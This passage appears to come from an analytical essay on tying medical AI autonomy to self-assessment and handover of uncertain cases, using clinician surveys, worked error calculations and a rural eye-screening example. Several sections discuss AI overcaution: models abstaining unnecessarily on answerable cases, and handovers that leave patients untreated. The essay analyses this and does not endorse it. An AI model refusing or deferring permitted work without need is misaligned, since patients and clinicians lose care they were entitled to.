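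Few wanted AI to prescribe without a clinician's approval. Support was 5% or less for new prescriptions of any kind and for renewals of high-risk drugs. For renewals of low-risk drugs, it was 23.5% if the patient had no complex medical problems and 14% if they did.

When asked about a system that hands over low-confidence cases, 67.4% of respondents chose the answer that they would not permit AI to prescribe without this feature. The share who would permit it with the feature may be lower, because the question had no option for people who would refuse either way, and the low support for autonomous prescribing suggests there were many of them.

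The clinicians also rated the safety of two systems against one that never handed over a case, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). The system with calibrated handover averaged 3.71 and the one with uncalibrated handover averaged 2.06, so on average they thought that handing over based on unreliable confidence was less safe than never handing over. They could be right if the feature falsely reassured a hospital, but even a poor handover rule sends some cases to a clinician. The questionnaire explained calibrated handover but not the uncalibrated kind, so the word "uncalibrated" may have influenced their answers.

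Another part of the survey described two cases that a system had handed over to a clinician, without using the terms aleatoric and epistemic. In one case, several drugs were defensible, and in the other, the training data contained few similar patients. The table shows the two most relevant answers about what the clinician should see.

| What the system should show | Several drugs are defensible | Patient is rare in the training data |
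|---|---|---|
| Competing options, with the system's confidence in each | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Only the patient's clinical data | 15.3% | 46.9% |

Many clinicians evidently find the distinction useful, but fewer than half wanted the system to withhold its recommendation even for the rare patient. The question also applied only to a system that had correctly identified the patient as rare, and identifying such patients may be the hardest part.

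The survey measured attitudes, and nobody received a drug from any of these systems, so it can't show whether handover based on confidence would prevent harm. LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that such a polarising topic probably attracted some negative bias. The results are more useful for predicting whether clinicians would accept a system and who they would want to set its limits. Only 5.3% of respondents thought the AI company should be mainly responsible for setting the handover threshold.

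### Who else could detect a problem in time?

People and fixed rules can also detect a problem before an AI system acts. Fixed rules can catch known dangers, as when staff ask about pregnancy before an eye-screening program runs, and a pharmacist may notice that two drugs interact. Neither safeguard depends on the system's self-assessment.

Monitoring can find dangers that nobody expected, but usually only after some patients have been harmed. Suppose reviewers check a random 5% of a system's decisions as soon as it makes them. On average, the system will have made about 20 errors by the time they find the first, which may be tolerable if it is prescribing acne cream but not if it is prescribing chemotherapy.

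Neither a system nor a doctor is likely to detect hidden confounding from an individual case, so a trial is needed to check for it before the hospital uses the system.

The argument for tying autonomy to self-assessment is strongest when an unexpected problem is visible in a single case, such as a scan from a new kind of machine. A trial that finished last year cannot reveal a problem with that scan, and a monthly review may come too late for the patient. If self-assessment works, it could protect that patient.

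### When the alarm fails along with the model

Suppose a system makes decisions for 10,000 patients, and its training data are a poor guide to 500 of them. If 30% of its decisions about those 500 are wrong, it makes 150 errors. Suppose also that the system is as likely to flag a right decision as a wrong one, and that clinicians correct every wrong decision it flags.

| Share of the 500 patients flagged | Errors prevented | Errors left |
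|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 150 |
| 20% | 30 | 120 |
| 80% | 120 | 30 |

The same system could flag 80% of patients whose scans come from an unfamiliar machine but only 20% of those for whom it relies on a shortcut, because a shortcut can make it more confident in a wrong diagnosis and so less likely to flag it. A hospital that had tested the flagging only on unfamiliar machines would expect 30 errors but could get 120.

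A detection rate of 80% can mislead if the system flags the wrong patients. Of the 500 decisions, 350 are right and 150 are wrong. If the system flags 325 of the right decisions and 75 of the wrong ones, it has flagged 80% of the patients but missed half of the errors. Of the 100 patients it did not flag, 75 would receive the wrong decision.

Current systems often fail to flag cases they should. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested language models on psychiatric cases that experts had judged to contain either enough information for a diagnosis or too little. The instructions allowed the models to abstain, but most diagnosed more than 60% of the cases with too little information, and Gemma-3-27B diagnosed over 90%. Mistral-3.1-24B was more cautious, but it also abstained on nearly 60% of the cases that contained enough information. In general, models that made fewer unsafe diagnoses more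 often abstained unnecessarily.

Those two models are fairly small and no longer recent, and newer ones have done better on some other tests of missing information. But clinicians have noticed the same problem in the software they use. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

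One reply is that a poor alarm is better than none. Flagging 20% of the patients still prevents 30 errors, which may be worth a modest number of false alarms. This is a good reason to include an alarm, but not to give the system more autonomy. A hospital that believed the system flagged 80% of these patients might let it treat 2,500 of them instead of 500, expecting the same 150 errors as with no alarm. If the system actually flagged only 20%, there would be 600 errors.

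### Could outside evidence do the job instead?

Another approach is to judge a system by its results and ignore its self-assessment. The philosophical version of this idea is reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* uses reliabilism to examine when a doctor is justified in believing that an AI system, such as a sepsis model, is trustworthy.

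Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version called computational reliabilism. Their example is an imaginary program, dose-AI, that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Doctors may be unable to follow its calculations, but they are justified in believing its results if the program is reliable. The theory compares two probabilities:

P(next results are trustworthy | the system is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | earlier results came from an unreliable system by luck)

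A run of correct doses is therefore not enough by itself, since it could be luck. Durán and Jongsma take four kinds of evidence of reliability from earlier work by Durán and Formanek:

- verification and validation, which compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core features of the model or a poor simplification in it
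- the record of earlier successes and failures in building and using such programs
- the judgement of experts.

None of these requires a program to recognise its own mistakes.

*Putting explainable AI in context* quotes and discusses a related argument by the ethicist Alex John London, who objects to the demand that medical AI explain its decisions. Doctors often don't know why a treatment works, so he considers careful testing of its practical benefits more important than an explanation. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* reports the common comparison with aspirin, which doctors used successfully as a painkiller before anyone understood how it worked.

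London's argument is about explanations, but it also applies to self-assessment. A good trial counts every wrong decision, including those the system was confident about. A system that harms few patients in a trial gives a hospital direct evidence of its safety, even if it never reports uncertainty.

This evidence has limits too, because a trial's average results can hide poor performance in a subgroup, such as the patients without chest drains, and may not apply at other hospitals. Durán and Jongsma point out that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatment, was not equally reliable at hospitals in New York and Copenhagen.

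Ordinary tests can also fail to reward a system for stopping. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of AI programs that use websites. The test gave zero both to a program that declined to answer and to one that leaked a user's credit card details. A hospital choosing a system by such scores could not tell a safe refusal from a dangerous mistake.

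### Combining outside evidence with self-assessment

In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma agree with the philosopher Thomas Grote that measures of uncertainty could count as another kind of evidence of a system's reliability, but cannot justify trust in its results by themselves. Grote's point weakens the argument for making autonomy depend on self-assessment alone. A hospital has to compare a system's stated confidence with real outcomes before it knows how much to rely on that confidence.

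*Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) turns a similar idea into promises that a hospital can check. The system's stated probabilities should match outcomes, and it should work for each relevant group of patients. When new patients differ from the training data, it should either remain accurate or become more uncertain as the difference grows. On this view, a system that remains accurate doesn't need to signal that anything has changed.

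The developer would supply evidence for each promise. The hospital's safety officer would verify that evidence every year and after any update or change in the patient population. If the results became significantly worse, the hospital could require retraining or suspend the system. Kelly acknowledges that many of the measures have no accepted threshold, so each hospital would have to set its own.

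Using both sources of evidence is more convincing than relying on either alone, because each can reveal failures that the other misses. In the blood marker example, comparing the model's probabilities with diagnoses would have exposed an error that a check on its uncertainty would have missed.

LaRocco and colleagues consider the objection that trials and narrow limits could be enough. They accept that medicine uses treatments nobody fully understands, and that regulators of self-driving cars rely on limited use and accident investigations. But they reply that once a system has authority to prescribe, each decision needs some signal of uncertainty that others can audit.

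The reply gives a good reason to keep records, since investigators need to know what the system did, but it does not show that every system needs to estimate its confidence. For a narrow task with standard inputs, a trial and fixed limits might keep harm low enough. Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, think AI can plausibly approach a doctor's performance only on such tasks, and only with large, representative training data, stable conditions and objectively measurable results.

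### Reliable is not the same as right to act

Doctors may disagree about what to do even when a prediction is reliable. Durán and Jongsma describe a program that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, to prevent a possible infection. Another waits for symptoms, to avoid side effects in a baby who may never become ill. Both are putting safety first, and a more accurate estimate of the risk might not settle the disagreement. Durán and Jongsma therefore want people to remain involved in the decision.

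Their example is a good reason for caution about decisions that involve such trade-offs, but it applies less to routine ones. For example, doctors and patients can agree in advance when a screening program should refer someone to a specialist. In the baby's case, calibrated confidence would not be enough for the program to act alone, because the decision involves a trade-off as well as questions of fact.

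Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, because it cannot be trustworthy. He fears that trust between patients and clinicians could suffer if patients have to rely on AI for medical decisions. On his view, better self-assessment could make a system more reliable but would not make it trustworthy.

The expert panel in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* defines trust more practically, as giving a system discretion over a particular task. By this definition, a hospital could trust a system to clear normal X-rays without trusting it to do anything else. The panel also says that people should encourage only well-founded trust.

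### Doctors have blind spots too

A doctor's experience is also a limited set of cases. A doctor who has treated few patients with dark skin may fail to recognise a rash on one, and may not realise that inexperience is the reason. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) cites evidence that experienced clinicians can also be overconfident. Workload and tiredness can make it harder for them to recognise when they should doubt their own reasoning.

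Medicine deals with gaps in doctors' experience mainly through outside checks, such as exams, supervised training, limits on what each specialist may do, and second opinions. A licensing exam doesn't measure how often doctors notice these gaps themselves. Rejecting an AI system only because it cannot detect every flaw in its training data would therefore be inconsistent if its results were as good as a doctor's.

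But an AI system's errors can spread differently from doctors' errors. Suppose 100 clinics each treat 100 patients with the same rare condition. If one doctor in ten misunderstands the condition, about 1,000 of the 10,000 patients get the wrong treatment. If every clinic uses the same program and there is a 10% chance that it has learned the wrong treatment, the expected number is also 1,000, but either all 10,000 patients would get the wrong treatment or none would. Checking with a second copy of the program would not catch the mistake, as checking with a second doctor might. One update could correct the program everywhere, though.

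Doctors can also resolve their doubts in ways a program may not be able to, such as examining the patient, asking another question or calling a colleague. A fair comparison would measure patient outcomes under each arrangement, including for patients whose doctor or program missed a problem.

### What happens after a handover

As with the threshold rule, handing over helps only if clinicians do better than the system on the cases it passes on. In the example of 500 patients, let d be the share the system flags and c the clinicians' error rate on those cases. If the system is wrong about 30% of flagged and unflagged cases alike, then:

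errors avoided = 500 × d × (0.30 − c)

If the system flags 80% and clinicians are wrong about 10% of the flagged cases, handing those cases to clinicians avoids 80 errors. If clinicians are wrong about 30%, the same rate as the system, it avoids none. If they are wrong about 40%, it adds 40 errors.

Clinicians do not always do better than AI. Greengrass cites research by Brodeur and colleagues in which an advanced language model outperformed doctors in several experiments on diagnosis and treatment decisions. In one experiment, the model and doctors gave second opinions on emergency department cases, and the judges did not know which opinions came from a person. Greengrass also cites randomised studies showing that access to a strong model does not necessarily improve doctors' decisions.

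These findings make it risky to assume that involving a doctor always makes a decision safer. But they describe average performance, and a system could be better than doctors on most cases but worse on those it flags, as in the German mammography simulation, where the system and radiologist together did better than either alone.

A handover can also change how clinicians decide. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment with invented patients who had acute respiratory failure, a sudden and dangerous failure of breathing. Each patient could have any combination of three causes, or none. An AI system either showed the clinician its predictions for all three or withheld those that might be harmful and told the clinician it had abstained.

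Withholding potentially harmful predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias. But it also made clinicians more likely to leave a condition untreated, perhaps because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The researchers assumed the system could identify which predictions were potentially harmful, so even good self-assessment would not necessarily prevent this problem.

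Nearly half of the prescribers surveyed wanted to see only clinical data when patients like theirs were rare in the training data, which would avoid pressure from a bad recommendation. In the experiment, however, clinicians who got no prediction tended to undertreat. A hospital should test how its staff respond when the system hands them a case, as well as how accurately the system chooses which cases to hand over.

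The arrangement could also become less safe over time. Greengrass warns that clinicians who rely on AI may lose skills, and that trainees may never develop them. If a system handles most ordinary cases, clinicians may have less practice when a difficult one arrives. Greengrass proposes testing clinicians periodically without AI. He also predicts that preserving more of their own reasoning will protect their skills, but this is still a hypothesis.

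Responsibility can also affect clinicians' decisions. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues note that under American malpractice law, doctors may be blamed both for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring helpful advice. They interviewed 20 people who develop, introduce or use healthcare AI, and found that systems sold as autonomous worked under almost complete human oversight. A clinician with only a minute to approve a case may therefore be held responsible for an error they had no real chance to find.

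### When caution leaves patients without care

The argument for handover usually assumes that a clinician is available. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) compares abstention to a family doctor's choice between making a doubtful diagnosis and sending the patient to a specialist. A wrong diagnosis can be catastrophic, but a referral takes time and resources, and some patients may never reach the specialist.

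Suppose a rural clinic screens 1,000 people with diabetes, 100 of whom have an eye disease that needs treatment. The nearest eye specialist is several hours away. If the clinic tells everyone to go, only 40% make the journey, so 40 of the 100 get treatment. An AI system that decides every case finds 90 of the 100. Because these patients know they probably have the disease, 80% of them travel, and 72 get treatment.

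Now suppose the system can hand over cases it is unsure about. Of the people with the disease, it finds 68, wrongly clears two and hands over the other 30. The table shows how the result depends on whether those 30 reach the specialist.

| What the clinic does | People with the disease wrongly cleared | People with the disease who reach the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Sends everyone to the specialist | 0 | 40 |
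| Lets the system decide every case | 10 | 72 |
| Hands over unsure cases, and 40% of them travel | 2 | 66 |
| Hands over unsure cases, and 80% of them travel | 2 | 78 |

With handover, the system makes fewer mistakes, but fewer people may get treatment, which the system's error rate doesn't measure. In this example, handover is better only if at least 59% of the patients the system passes on reach the specialist.

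Excess caution can also mislead people about the evidence. *Computer Says* (Starke, Drogt and Jongsma) argues that AI systems should make the limits of their knowledge visible, and that this is arguably an ethical requirement in high-stakes medicine. But it adds that when the evidence is strong, a very cautious answer can be as misleading as an overconfident one. The article is about AI that works with doctors, but the warning matters even more when no doctor can overrule an unnecessary handover.

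### Self-assessment as a necessary condition

Kompa and colleagues consider the ability to say "I don't know" necessary for using medical AI safely. For prescribing, LaRocco and colleagues also require calibrated confidence and a record of each decision. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, the report of an expert workshop, says that a system should tell doctors when it cannot give an accurate answer for a particular patient.

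At the rural clinic, this position would rule out the system that decides every case, however good its trial results. The clinic could use the system that hands over some cases if there was evidence that it could identify the patients it was likely to misdiagnose. Supporters could point out that nobody at the clinic has the expertise to spot a wrong eye diagnosis, so a warning from the system may be the patient's only protection.

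The requirement could also do harm. If the only available system had no handover, the clinic would have to go back to sending everyone to the specialist, and 40 people would get treatment instead of 72. A clinic without a specialist most needs a warning but is least able to respond to one. A strict rule is easier to defend where the clinic can arrange a quick review, or where a wrong decision could cause severe and irreversible harm.

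### Outside evidence as sufficient

London's emphasis on testing gives the strongest support for letting a system act on outside evidence alone. Durán and Jongsma make the weaker claim that evidence of reliability can justify believing a system's results, but not acting on them without further thought. Neither argument was written to defend autonomous AI that cannot hand over a case.

On this view, the rural clinic could let the system decide every case if trials at similar clinics had shown that patients benefited. The clinic would exclude the same kinds of patients the trials excluded and keep checking the results. In the example, 32 more people would get treatment than if the clinic sent everyone to the specialist, even though the system would wrongly clear ten.

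The clinic might struggle to do the checking. If it screened 1,000 people a year and had a specialist re-examine a random 5% of those the system cleared, it would find about one missed case every two years. If the number of missed cases doubled, it would still find only about one a year, and the increase would be hard to distinguish from chance. It would have to combine its results with those of other clinics, but the combined figures might hide a problem that affected only its own patients.

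Outside evidence is therefore a stronger basis for autonomy when many similar patients took part in trials and someone can monitor the results on a large enough scale. If the clinic serves a community that the trials left out, good average results elsewhere are a weak reason to let the system act without any warning signal.

### Self-assessment as permission only to do less

A third position lets outside evidence set the limits of a system's autonomy and uses self-assessment only to narrow them:

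cases the system decides alone = cases within the tested limits that raise no warning

The system can send a case to a clinician when its confidence is low, but high confidence never allows it to take on a new kind of patient or treatment.

None of these sources defends exactly this position, but some come close. Jia and colleagues would have a pathologist review every abnormal result from their bowel-tissue program, whatever the program's confidence. Greengrass wants AI to show clinicians uncertainty without declaring their reasoning adequate. He also says that clinicians should not treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient does not have a disease. This is the same asymmetry, since a warning is a reason to look again but its absence does not show that nothing is wrong.

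The main advantage is that a faulty alarm cannot justify giving the system more freedom. A hospital could not expand the system from 500 poorly represented patients to 2,500 on the basis of its self-assessment. It would first need evidence about how those patients fared. Within the tested limits, the system would never make more errors than if it decided every case, because warnings only remove cases from the system.

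Reducing the system's errors does not guarantee better results for patients. At the rural clinic, using warnings would reduce the number of people wrongly cleared from ten to two, but only 66 would get treatment if most of those handed over did not make the journey. The clinic would have to account for the journey when choosing its threshold, or change what a handover involves.

For example, the clinic could send the uncertain photographs to a specialist electronically. If the specialist recognised the disease in 28 of the 30 people referred, and 80% of those people then travelled, about 77 of the original 100 would get treatment. The system would still have to stay within its tested limits, so a confident result would not allow it to screen patients the trials had excluded or prescribe treatment for the disease it found.
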